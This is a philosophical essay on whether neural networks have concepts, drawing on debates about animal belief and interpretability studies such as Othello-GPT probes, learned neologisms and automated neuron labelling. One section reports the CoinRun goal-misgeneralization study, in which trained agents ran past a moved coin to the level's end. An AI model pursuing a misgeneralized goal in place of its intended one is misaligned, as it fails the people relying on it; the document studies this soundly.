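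Critics of interpretationism object that it attributes beliefs far too readily. We can predict a thermostat's behavior by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants the room warmer. If successful prediction is enough for having beliefs, the thermostat has them, and perhaps a concept of temperature as well.

One answer is that the intentional stance is justified only when it improves our predictions. We can predict a thermostat or an alarm clock just as well from its design, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. But this answer makes the attribution depend on what the observer knows. A programmer who completely understood a chess program could predict it from its design too, and it would be odd if the program lost its beliefs because she understood it.

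Dennett had another answer, which accepts that the difference is one of degree. Nothing ties the thermostat's control mechanism to temperature, since someone could connect it to different equipment and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, it becomes harder to reconnect it to some other subject without rebuilding it. This also helps answer Quine, because each extra link between a system and the world rules out some reinterpretations. A thermostat has so few links that attributing a "concept of temperature" to it goes well beyond the evidence.

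Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. He counts these as generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. This avoids the argument about minds, but the critic can still doubt whether such a thin notion of representation tells us anything.

Lookup tables are a harder case. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. It behaves like an intelligent person but does no thinking. A table could also replace an image classifier, though for black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 pixels it would need 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion. If the table gave the same answers as a trained network, we could predict both equally well by taking the intentional stance, and a strict interpretationist would have to say that both have the concept or that neither does.

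A defender can say that such a table would be too large to exist. Even for pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, it would need about 10²³⁶ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So in practice, anything that sorts such pictures well must exploit regularities in them. This explains why behaviour is good evidence of how a system works internally, but it does not answer Block, whose point was about what would follow if the table did exist. To say that the table lacks the concept, an interpretationist has to accept that something other than behaviour helps determine whether a system has it.

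### Behaviour and internal evidence

The obvious candidate is how the system produces its answers. In the table, changing the answer for one picture of a dog leaves the other answers unchanged. In a network, changing one weight usually affects how it treats many pictures. Chris Leong, commenting on jbkjr's essay, gives a simpler example of why the inside matters. From the outside, a metal ball may look like an agent pursuing goals when the agent is actually a person moving it with a hidden magnet.

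One way interpretationists can let internal facts count is to treat them as evidence about behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in another comment on the essay that even if the intentional stance has predicted a system well in every situation so far, that gives us no reason to expect it to do so in a new kind of situation. For that we need something more, such as knowledge of the mechanism. jbkjr agreed, and replied that we still use the intentional stance to identify what we want the mechanism to explain. On this approach, a researcher who examines a dog classifier's internals and finds that it relies on grass has learned that it will fail indoors. Those failures are what make the attribution wrong, and the internal evidence lets the researcher predict them before anyone observes them.

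Alternatively, internal facts can help to make the attribution true. Lewis's physical facts and Chalmers's computational facts both include what happens inside the system, so a lookup table and a network could have different attitudes even if they gave the same answer to every possible picture. This deals with Block's machine, but it gives up the idea that behaviour alone settles what a system believes. It also requires a rule about which internal differences matter. Two networks trained from different starting weights also differ inside, but few people would conclude from this alone that only one of them has the concept of a dog.

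## Whether a system without language can have a concept we can state

We can ask a person what they mean by "dog", but we cannot ask an animal or a non-linguistic network (one whose inputs and outputs are not human language, such as an image classifier or a chess program). Davidson and Stephen Stich argued that we are not justified in saying that a dog believes anything, because nobody can say exactly what it believes. Their reasoning would also count against crediting a non-linguistic network with the concept of a dog.

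### The dog and the tree

Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat and then stands barking up a tree. We naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the tree. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, set out the argument against saying so:

1. We are justified in ascribing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in ascribing specific beliefs to them.
2. We are not justified in ascribing specific beliefs to animals.
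3. So we are not justified in ascribing beliefs to animals.

The first premise is plausible because we can't explain why the dog barks at this tree by saying only that it has some belief or other; the explanation has to mention the cat.

One of Davidson's two reasons for the second premise is that reports of belief draw very fine distinctions. Someone can believe that Superman caught Lois Lane without believing that Clark Kent did, although they are the same man. Couto (2022), in *Can There Be Thought Without Words?*, applies this to a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner comes home. If his owner is the President of the United States, Fido might believe that his owner is home, that the President is home, or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is in the President's official residence. All of these beliefs fit the wagging, and without speech there is no way to choose between them.

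The other reason is holism, the view that a belief gets its content from its place among many other beliefs. To believe anything about trees, a creature must also believe, for example, that trees grow and have roots. Davidson held that most of these further beliefs must be true, since someone who was wrong about almost everything to do with trees would not be thinking about trees. He also thought there must be endlessly many of them, far more than anyone would attribute to a dog. In his version of the argument, the dog's state is not a belief because a belief must have an exact content and the dog's state has none.

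Stich accepted holism but drew a different conclusion from it. On whether animals have beliefs, he borrowed an answer from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." As Starzak and Newen read him, a creature could have beliefs even if it had only a few, so a dog might have some. But we can report a dog's belief only in our own words, and those words express contents that depend on our other beliefs. Even if everything the dog believed about trees were true, it would share too few of our beliefs for "tree" to be the right word.

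### What Davidson denied

Philosophers disagree about how strong a claim Davidson meant to make about non-human animals. *Davidson on Believers*, which opposes him, takes him to claim that they cannot have beliefs or desires. Couto argues that he claimed only that we could never confirm that they have them.

Couto's evidence includes a passage in which Davidson discusses trying to find out, without asking, whether someone believes that there is a largest prime number. Davidson calls the attempt absurd because we have "no good idea how to set about authenticating" such a belief without communication, not because it would be hard. Davidson also described his link between thought and speech as a proposal that we need not accept. On Couto's reading, we may say that Fido believes his owner is home if this helps us predict what Fido will do. But being able to predict Fido's behaviour this way doesn't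 show that he literally has the belief, because we could explain the same behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

Another of Davidson's arguments is hard to fit into this reading. He held that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which means understanding that its beliefs may be false. He thought a creature can acquire that concept only by comparing its view of the world with someone else's, which takes language. If so, a creature without language has no beliefs, whether or not anyone can check. Davidson conceded that both assumptions are open to question, so Couto's reading works best as an account of what remains of his position if they are false.

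Davidson's argument implies that training a network does not teach it that it made errors. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and adults seem to correct them, which looks like a simple awareness of error. Davidson replied that correcting a creature's behaviour does not teach it that the behaviour was incorrect, and he compared toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. Training a classifier is at least as close to fixing a bathtub, because an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error and the network need not represent that it made one.

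### Approximate contents

Starzak and Newen reject both premises. Against the second, they argue that an ascription can be approximate and still explain what an animal does.

They borrow an example from Eric Schwitzgebel. A boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks that Ms Sanchez is too strict. Davy does not know his teacher's name, so the report does not capture how he thinks of her, but it still explains why he is crying. According to holism, a belief's content depends on all the believer's other beliefs. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so inexact reports like this one are normal. If a report had to match a belief's content exactly, we could not say what our neighbours believe, let alone people who lived 2,000 years ago. We can do so because their beliefs are similar enough to ours for the purpose at hand.

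We also adjust how much understanding we assume to suit the believer. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't assume that she can define "uncle". The ascription still explains why she has started painting him a picture.

Rats in a maze with eight arms can learn that if they find ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, they will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen argue that this is more than a habit of turning into one arm after another, because the rats' states have separate components for the kind of food, the place and the time, and the rats can quickly rearrange these when the rule changes or some arms stop mattering. "The rat believes there will be chocolate in arm 7 at midday" is only roughly right, since a rat does not understand chocolate or midday as an adult human does. But it lets us predict what the rat will do and how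 its behaviour will change when it learns something new.

Starzak and Newen dispute the first premise, arguing that we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what they are. The smell of oleic acid triggers some ants to carry dead nestmates out of the nest, so anyone who knows that an ant has registered the smell can predict what it will do. But what a belief leads to depends on what else the believer thinks and wants. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach for a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. So the test for belief is whether an animal can use the same information for many kinds of behaviour, including new ones.

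Learning alone is not enough to make a state a belief. The piping plover, a ground-nesting bird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but once it classifies something near the nest as a predator, the display is its only response. Learning changes what triggers the display but gives the bird no other use for the information. Starzak and Newen conclude that states can be more or less like beliefs, depending on how many uses the animal has for them.

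This test suits networks because a researcher can apply it without deciding whether a network's concept is *dog* or *fluffy thing*. If a state in a classifier only raises the score for the label "dog", it resembles the plover's representation of a predator. Training may make its triggers more accurate, but it still has only one use. If a robot used the same state to avoid a dog, follow it or wait for it to leave, depending on the robot's goal, that state would be more like a belief.

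Their defence of approximate contents is harder to apply to neural networks. They think we can describe animals' beliefs approximately because we share many basic abilities with animals, including ways of representing objects, space, number and other agents. A dog, like a person, treats a cat as an object that still exists when it is out of sight. A classifier trained on separate photographs may have no representation of lasting objects. If so, "it has the concept of a dog" could be a much worse approximation than "the dog believes the cat is in the tree".

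### Exact thoughts without exact sentences

Jacob Beck accepts that animals think and that we cannot say precisely what they think, but he holds that an animal's thought can still have a definite content that none of our sentences expresses exactly. He calls this inability to find the right words "indeterminacy", though it is not indeterminacy of reference.

Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, illustrates the difficulty of stating such a concept with a dog digging for a bone. "It believes there is a bone underground" seems to credit the dog with too much, since it presumably does not know that bones are parts of skeletons. "It believes there is food underground" is too general, because the dog prefers bones to vegetables or noodles and treats them differently. Other phrases fail in similar ways. Danón reports that Beck considers four explanations for these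 repeated failures.

The first explanation is that scientists have not had enough time to find sentences that express animals' thoughts exactly. Beck rejects this because forty years of research have taught us a lot about how animals think without bringing us noticeably closer to such sentences.

Another possible explanation is that animals have thoughts we could put into words if they could tell us what they were. Beck replies that experiments can take the place of conversation. To find out whether someone prefers pears to apples, we can ask her, or offer her both fruits on many occasions and see which she takes. In The Next Web's *Human language stops us from understanding how animals think* (2019), he adds that teaching a chimpanzee called Sarah a rudimentary language only turned the puzzle about what she was thinking into a puzzle about what her words meant.

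Alternatively, the contents of animal thought may be too unfamiliar for us to state. Beck objects that we can usually learn unfamiliar contents through study, as when a historian learns what Aristotle meant by *psyche* or a physics student learns what "inertia" means. He also objects that the contents of animal thought may not be unfamiliar. The psychologist Susan Carey has collected evidence that humans share with other species several innate systems, known as core cognition, for representing things such as physical objects and agents.

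Beck favours the remaining explanation, which is format. We translate a sentence by matching its words with ours. He thinks that animal thoughts also have parts, but that these are put together so differently from a sentence that none of them matches a word. He compares describing an animal's thought to translating the *Mona Lisa*. "A woman smirking slyly" is accurate, but there are many ways to smirk slyly and the painting shows only one. Listing the colour at every point on the canvas would be exact, but it would tell us how to reproduce the picture without translating what it depicts.

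Danón accepts that format causes some of the trouble but thinks that unfamiliar content does too. She uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between expressing a content and describing it. A scholar of Aristotle can explain how *psyche* differs from "soul" and "mind" without finding an English phrase that means *psyche*. Translators often fail to find such a phrase and use footnotes instead, and some of these problems have lasted much longer than forty years. So Beck's historical cases do not show that study lets us express unfamiliar content, which is what he needs to show.

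She also questions the appeal to core cognition. Beck himself holds that people struggle to put their own core representations into words. We may represent objects the way a dog does and still find those representations very unlike the concepts our words express.

Finally, she argues that the painting and the dog are hard to describe for different reasons. "Woman" and "smile" do apply to the *Mona Lisa*, and more detail would complete the description. In the digging dog's case, "bone" itself may be the wrong word, which more detail would not correct. The dog may group bones with things we would not call bones, or represent them only as things to chew.

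### A complete record of the activations

Researchers can't record everything that happens in a dog's brain, but they can record every activation in a neural network, rerun the network on the same picture with one thing changed, and repeat this millions of times. This affects the arguments about animals in different ways.

Turning from animals to neural networks greatly weakens the explanation that we can't state a system's concepts because it can't talk, which Beck already thought weak. It also makes it harder to dismiss the explanation that researchers haven't had enough time. The forty years of disappointing research Beck cites were spent on animals, and interpretability researchers have worked for less time with far better access to what they study. They may still find exact descriptions of some states.

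The record would not satisfy Davidson, who held that we do not know what would count as confirming a thought when there is no communication, and who regarded the study of the brain as irrelevant to understanding the mind. The record helps more with describing what Fido thinks about his owner. If a network's state changes with a person's face but not with his job, "the President is home" describes that state badly. Many descriptions would still remain, because "my owner" and "the person with this face" may pick out the same man in every test.

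Unfamiliar content is a better explanation for networks than for animals. Beck's empirical objection relied on systems that humans and other species share through evolution, and a network has no such ancestry. Training may push a network towards human categories, particularly when people supplied the labels. But image networks also use texture patterns that people do not, which is the kind of difference Danón has in mind.

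The explanation from format also applies, and a complete record of the network's state does not remove it. Suppose a researcher records the state of a 512-unit layer, for any given picture, as a list of 512 numbers. Anyone with the list could put the layer back into exactly the same state. The list specifies the vehicle completely, but it does not give us the content, any more than a list of the keys for typing out a newspaper page would.

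However, we can sometimes state the content of a numerical representation exactly. In Shea's machine that moves along a line, one register varies with the distance from the start. If the register holds 3.2 and the scale is in metres, "the machine is 3.2 metres from the start" expresses the content as exactly as the register does. We can state the content because we know which quantity the number measures. When a dog unit's activation is 0.62, we can write down the number, but we don't know whether it measures fluffiness, the probability of a dog, or something we have no word for. Here the unfamiliar content is more of an obstacle than the numerical format.

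Format matters more when a state has many parts that do not correspond to separate words. Researchers can look for parts that do correspond to words, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. If the directions it finds recurred in many combinations and contributed the same thing each time, the network's format would be more sentence-like than Beck thinks an animal's is. Researchers would have to test whether a given network's states break up in this way.

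### Tests of concept possession

Some philosophers think that a system can represent dogs without having the concept of a dog. As Danón explains, Beck calls a thought conceptual only if it consists of parts that combine freely, as words do. This requirement comes from Gareth Evans's generality constraint, under which anyone who can think *a is F* and *b is G* must also be able to think *a is G* and *b is F*. For example, someone who can think that the dog is brown and the cat is white must also be able to think that the dog is white and the cat is brown.

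A stricter test combines the generality constraint with a condition on content. To have the concept of a dog, a system must represent dogs. On theories that tie content to function, it represents dogs only if doing so helps it do its job. A program whose only job is to continue text may therefore need to represent only words. An image classifier does better on this condition, because its job concerns what is in the picture, but it may fail the generality constraint. If it has one state for brown dogs and another for white cats, and neither has a separate part for colour, it cannot recombine them to represent a white dog.

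The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way to satisfy the constraint. An animal satisfies it weakly if it would represent a blue fruit when it saw one, and more strongly if it can also form new combinations without being prompted by anything in front of it. Many image classifiers could at best satisfy the constraint weakly, since they respond only to the picture they receive. A chess program that searches ahead does better in one respect, because it represents positions that are not on the board. It may or may not do so by recombining parts that work like concepts.

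Passing the strict test would not show that a network has *our* concept. People can borrow concepts through words. In Tyler Burge's example, a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh still has the concept of arthritis, although arthritis affects only the joints, because he shares the word with doctors and would accept their correction. A chatbot could perhaps borrow concepts in this way too. A network without language has no words through which to borrow concepts, so the content of its states has to come from its training and use. If these pick out a category slightly different from *dog*, there is no deference to human speakers to correct the difference.

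Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* describes a richer kind of thinking, which Fisher illustrates in *Distinctively Human* with the concept of lavender. We can use this concept in abstract reasoning, for example to infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple. When someone wonders whether to plant lavender by her front door, the same concept lets her imagine the scent, the colour and the sound of bees. Shea says that concepts "plug and play" because they connect general reasoning with specialised systems for perception, movement and feeling. Fisher argues that language models cannot think in this way, because they cannot see, smell or pick lavender and so cannot simulate doing so.

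Shea does not insist on it. In his reply to her in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, he treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can have several definitions. A demanding definition would require everything he describes in human thinking, including working memory and control of attention. A much less demanding one would require only the capacity for general-purpose combination, so young children, some computational systems and perhaps some animals would count as having concepts. He adds that a language model that has learned how similar colours are to each other might even have something like a sensory system in which to run simulations.

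The thinner definition is close to the generality constraint, so the two tests agree about many non-linguistic networks. A classifier that cannot recombine its states fails both. But the strict test also requires a job that concerns dogs, while Shea's demanding definition requires a certain organisation of the mind. A vision network is likely to fail Shea's demanding definition because it has rich information about how things look but perhaps no general-purpose labels to connect that information with reasoning. This is the opposite of the reason Fisher gives for language models.

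Shea recommends stating which attributes we mean and what they explain. For example, instead of saying "the network has the concept of a dog", a researcher can separately claim that the network represents dogs and that it cannot recombine this representation with others. Evidence can then count against one claim and not the other.

### New words for machine concepts

If a network's contents do not match our words, we could coin words that do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a communication problem. These neologisms could name machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good neologism would be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey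 something precise. To show that the idea can work, they trained one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied.

The method relies on how a language model reads text. The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers add a new word, written here as "~concept", and collect responses that share some quality, such as being very short. They then put the new word into requests such as "Give me a ~concept answer" and adjust its embedding until the model tends to respond in the same way as the examples. They freeze all the model's other weights. If *e* is the new embedding, *x* a request containing the new word and *y* an example response, the aim is to find an *e* that makes

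P(*y* | *x*, *e*)

high across the examples. The model itself does not change, so the new word has to work through abilities the model already has.

This gives researchers a way to control the model, but it does not show that "~concept" behaves like a word rather than just a switch. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, which summarizes this work and a later paper, describes an early experiment that bears on this. The researchers trained a new word on single-sentence responses and asked the model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms. One of its answers was "lack". They took this for a failure until they tried the ordinary word "lack" in a prompt, asking for a tiramisu recipe as "a lack answer". The model replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." This was closer to the effect of the new word than the reply they got when they asked for a single-sentence answer. "Lack"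 also worked to some extent on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call such a word a "machine-only synonym".

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), which Hewitt wrote with Oyvind Tafjord and the same two colleagues, extends this to longer descriptions. The researchers asked the model a set of questions about each new word, such as what kinds of responses it describes, and had Gemini summarise the answers. Some questions produced nothing useful for some words. To test a description, they replaced the new word with it in a request and checked whether the model behaved the same way. They also combined up to three concepts in one request, and found new words controlled the responses better than a few examples in the prompt did.

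The descriptions vary in quality. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one description mentioned a complete lack of understanding of the prompt, which is roughly right. Another mentioned truncated sentences and missing words, although an incorrect answer can be fluent and complete. Testing a description by its effects is therefore better than simply trusting it. But the test shows only that two expressions affect the model similarly, so the success of "lack" does not tell us what the model represents when it reads either word. The researchers also acknowledge that they do not yet know when a model will describe a new word successfully.

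Each step of this method uses the model's command of language. The new word fits into an English request, the model answers questions about it in English, and researchers replace it with other English words in the test. A network that plays chess or models proteins has no language to use in these steps. A researcher could approximate the training step by searching for a direction that makes a chess network play in a certain style when added to its activations. But the network could not describe the direction or suggest a synonym for it. The researcher would have to write the description herself or get a language model to write one, and either would be interpreting the network from outside, as a biologist interprets a dog.

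She could still coin a word for the direction and teach it to other people through examples, much as researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts from a chess program. She would then not need a translation, just as English-speaking philosophers can use *psyche* without finding an equivalent. But coining a word does not make the content exact. The short responses that taught the model its new word fitted "brief", "one sentence long" and "terse in tone", and telling these apart would have required different examples. People who learn a word for a network's state from examples can likewise agree on every example and still mean different things by the word.

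## Whether experiments can separate the rival contents

A reply of two very short sentences would help to show whether a learned word means "brief" or "one sentence long", because it fits only the first. Researchers can investigate the content of an internal state in the same way:

1. List the candidate contents.
2. Find or make inputs on which the candidates disagree.
3. Record whether the state occurs on those inputs.
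4. Intervene on the state, and check which candidate best predicts what the rest of the network then does.
5. Report every candidate that survives.

Most inputs cannot separate the rival contents, because either both contents apply to them or neither does. In the invented example of a dog unit and 1,000 photographs, only 200 photographs fit just one of *dog* and *fluffy thing*: 100 smooth-haired dogs and 100 fluffy things that were not dogs. The unit fired at 15 of the smooth-haired dogs and 90 of the fluffy things that were not dogs, which strongly favours *fluffy thing*.

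An intervention can instead favour *dog*. If switching the unit on makes the network answer "dog" for a picture of an empty room, the later layers are using the unit as a sign of a dog. This is weak evidence, because a network that can only answer "dog" or "no dog" cannot report fluff. The two results do not conflict, and more measurements of the same kinds would not show which matters more. To decide that, a researcher first needs to know whether a vector's content depends on its relation to inputs or to outputs, a question Williams and colleagues raise.

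*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. It gives the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Which hypotheses survive therefore always depends on which tests researchers have tried.

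### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

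She takes these from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a definition.

A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the activations meet the information criterion. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

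where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. In the example of 1,000 photographs, there are 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a dog. Knowing whether the unit fired reduces this to 0.71, so the unit carries 0.26 bits about dogs. By the same calculation it carries 0.69 bits about fluffy things. Both candidates could therefore meet the criterion.

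To test whether a system uses information about a property, a researcher removes that information from the activations, leaves everything else in place, and checks whether the system does worse. Harding discusses two difficulties with this test. First, nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so she requires the intervention to reduce it for every plausible probe, and suggests that plausible probes are linear and as small as possible. Second, the same activations can carry information about several properties, so removing information about one may damage information about another. The second difficulty is severe for rival contents, because the properties they involve often occur together. Dogs and fluffy things usually do, so erasing a unit's information about dogs also erases much of its information about fluffiness. If the network then does worse, the result supports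 both candidates.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if a state of the model can misrepresent a word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes attributions less general.

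Even if we keep the third criterion, it will rarely help us choose between serious candidates for the content. The candidates differ in which firings they make mistakes, but all of them make some firings mistakes, so all of them meet the criterion.

### Black or white, mine or yours

The best-known case in which researchers revised the exact content they attributed to a network concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and the researchers gave it no information about the rules or the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01%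 of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they excluded every game with a particular opening move from the training data, its error rate was still 0.02%, so it had not just memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but probes with two layers were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or extra move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

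In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. An obvious alternative reading was that the network had states for black and white discs.

| Labels for each square | Kind of probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
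| Black, white, empty | Two layers | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels can be told apart because a disc that stays black is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. If a direction in the network's activations meant *black*, activity along it should stay the same when the turn passes, whereas if it meant *mine*, the activity should change. The linear probe for "mine" succeeds because activity along one direction does change in this way.

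A little algebra shows why the linear probe for colours failed. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *t* be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. If we write black as 1 and white as −1, then

colour = *m* × *t*

Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* as separate directions. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *k*, and answers "black" when the sum is positive. For black discs, *m* and *t* are equal, so *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be positive, which requires *k* to be positive. For white discs they are opposite, so *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k* must both be negative, which requires *k* to be negative. No value of *k* satisfies both, so a linear probe cannot classify every disc correctly. A two-layer probe can compute the product *mt*, so it can recover the colours even if the network never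 does.

The interventions did much less to separate the readings. Nanda and colleagues flipped discs by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction, and got 0.10 errors per case, about the same as Li and colleagues. At any one moment, changing a disc from mine to yours is the same as changing its colour, so success on this test supports both readings. Nanda and colleagues also found separate evidence for *mine* in the network's attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

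Later studies support the revised reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the accuracy of a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5%, and that the method worked even for a network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in its review of this research, presents the "mine" and "yours" probes as an extension of the original finding.

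Chalmers still describes Othello-GPT as modelling a board with black and white tiles. He may be right, because a system that has information about who owns each disc and whose turn it is has enough information to work out the colours. The coarser attribution, that the system represents the board, was true on both readings, so it still held after researchers changed their minds about the exact content.

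The content *mine* also has rivals. Nanda and colleagues assigned their labels by whether the move number was odd or even. But in Othello a player with no legal move has to pass, and the network's vocabulary has no symbol for a pass. After a pass, "black on odd moves and white on even ones" may no longer pick out the discs of the player whose turn it is. Researchers cannot tell from overall accuracy which of the two the network follows, so they would have to examine games with passes separately.

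The network may also have other ways to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it sometimes computed the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in the game, when few squares are empty, a simpler rule might be enough. Changing the board state still changed the predictions in these positions, with 0.112 errors per case, so the state passes the test for use even if the network does not always depend on it.

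### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the far right end. During training, an agent that aimed for the coin would have acted the same way and earned the same rewards as one that aimed for the end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure was much rarer in agents trained with the coin moved in a small share of the levels.

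A moved coin does not always separate the two goals, because an agent on its way to the end may touch the coin by accident. Suppose the coin lies on the route to the end in 60 of 100 levels and on a side ledge in the other 40. An agent that wants only to reach the end will collect 60 coins and may look like a fairly good coin collector. A competent agent that wants the coin will also collect it in the other 40 levels, so those are the ones to report. (These numbers are invented.)

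The experiment is evidence against the content *coin*, but it doesn't establish *the far end of the level*. The agent might be heading for the wall that closes the level, or simply moving right. A researcher could test these possibilities by building a level that ends on the left, or by putting a similar wall halfway along.

The right candidate may also be missing from the list. In another of Langosco's experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem, as if they had learned *yellow* rather than *line*. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. An agent's preference could depend on the random seed for its training run alone. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one of the image's colour channels, the separate grids of numbers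 for red, green and blue. *Yellow* predicted the choice between the line and the gem, but it only approximated what the agents detected.

### Scoring written labels

A sparse autoencoder can produce too many directions for people to test by hand, so researchers use language models to label them and score the labels. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a version of this method for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a label. Then, given only the label, it predicted how active the neuron would be at each word of other passages. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity, with 1 for a perfect match.

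In one published example, a neuron was active in passages about Marvel's superhero films. GPT-4 labelled it "references to movies, characters, and entertainment", and the label scored about 0.34. The label is true of the passages, but it also covers much text about other films and programmes.

Other scoring methods only ask a judge to predict which passages will activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 passages, and we compare three labels. (The numbers are invented.)

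| Label | Passages it covers | Covered passages that activate the feature | Activating passages that it covers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvel films | 70 | 60 (86%) | 60% | 79% |
| Superheroes | 110 | 85 (77%) | 85% | 91% |
| Entertainment | 400 | 100 (25%) | 100% | 83% |

Balanced accuracy averages a label's success rates on activating and non-activating passages. "Entertainment" scores higher than "Marvel films" on this measure, even though the feature is inactive in three quarters of the passages that "entertainment" covers. "Entertainment" does cover every passage that activates the feature. F1, another common measure, combines the share of activating passages that a label covers with the share of covered passages that activate the feature. It ranks "Marvel films" higher, at 71% compared with 40% for "entertainment".

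The score also depends on which non-activating passages the test includes. In the example, a third of them are about entertainment. If a researcher replaced all the non-activating passages with ordinary text, only 5% of which was about entertainment, "entertainment" would score 97.5% and "superheroes" only about 92%. The broad label would score higher because the test contained too few passages that fit one label but not the other. Researchers can make the test harder by adding near misses, such as reviews of films without superheroes.

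A high score may not reflect anything the network learned. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that found such scores can be high even for random structure. Passing this test also satisfies only a version of Harding's information criterion, not her criterion of use.

### Distant causes and nearby cues

We recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, points out that a state we use to recognise cows will therefore correlate better with a combination of these cues than with cows. A horse in a cow costume, with recorded mooing and the right smell, could trigger the state. Philosophers call it the problem of distal content to explain why we should say that the state represents cows, which are "distal" (distant), and not the nearby, "proximal" cues.

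Buckner shows how the problem affects experiments on chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant one can see. It might represent what the dominant one sees, or only whether there is a clear line from its eyes to the food. The philosopher Robert Lurz designed an experiment to find out:

1. Both chimpanzees learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake.
2. Only the low-ranking chimpanzee learns that yellow objects look orange through a red transparent barrier.
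3. In the test, there is a real yellow banana behind the red barrier, as seen by the dominant chimpanzee.

The dominant chimpanzee has a clear line of gaze to the banana, so a low-ranking chimpanzee that went only by lines of gaze would leave the banana alone. Lurz argues that if the low-ranking chimpanzee takes it, this is evidence that it represents how the banana looks to its rival.

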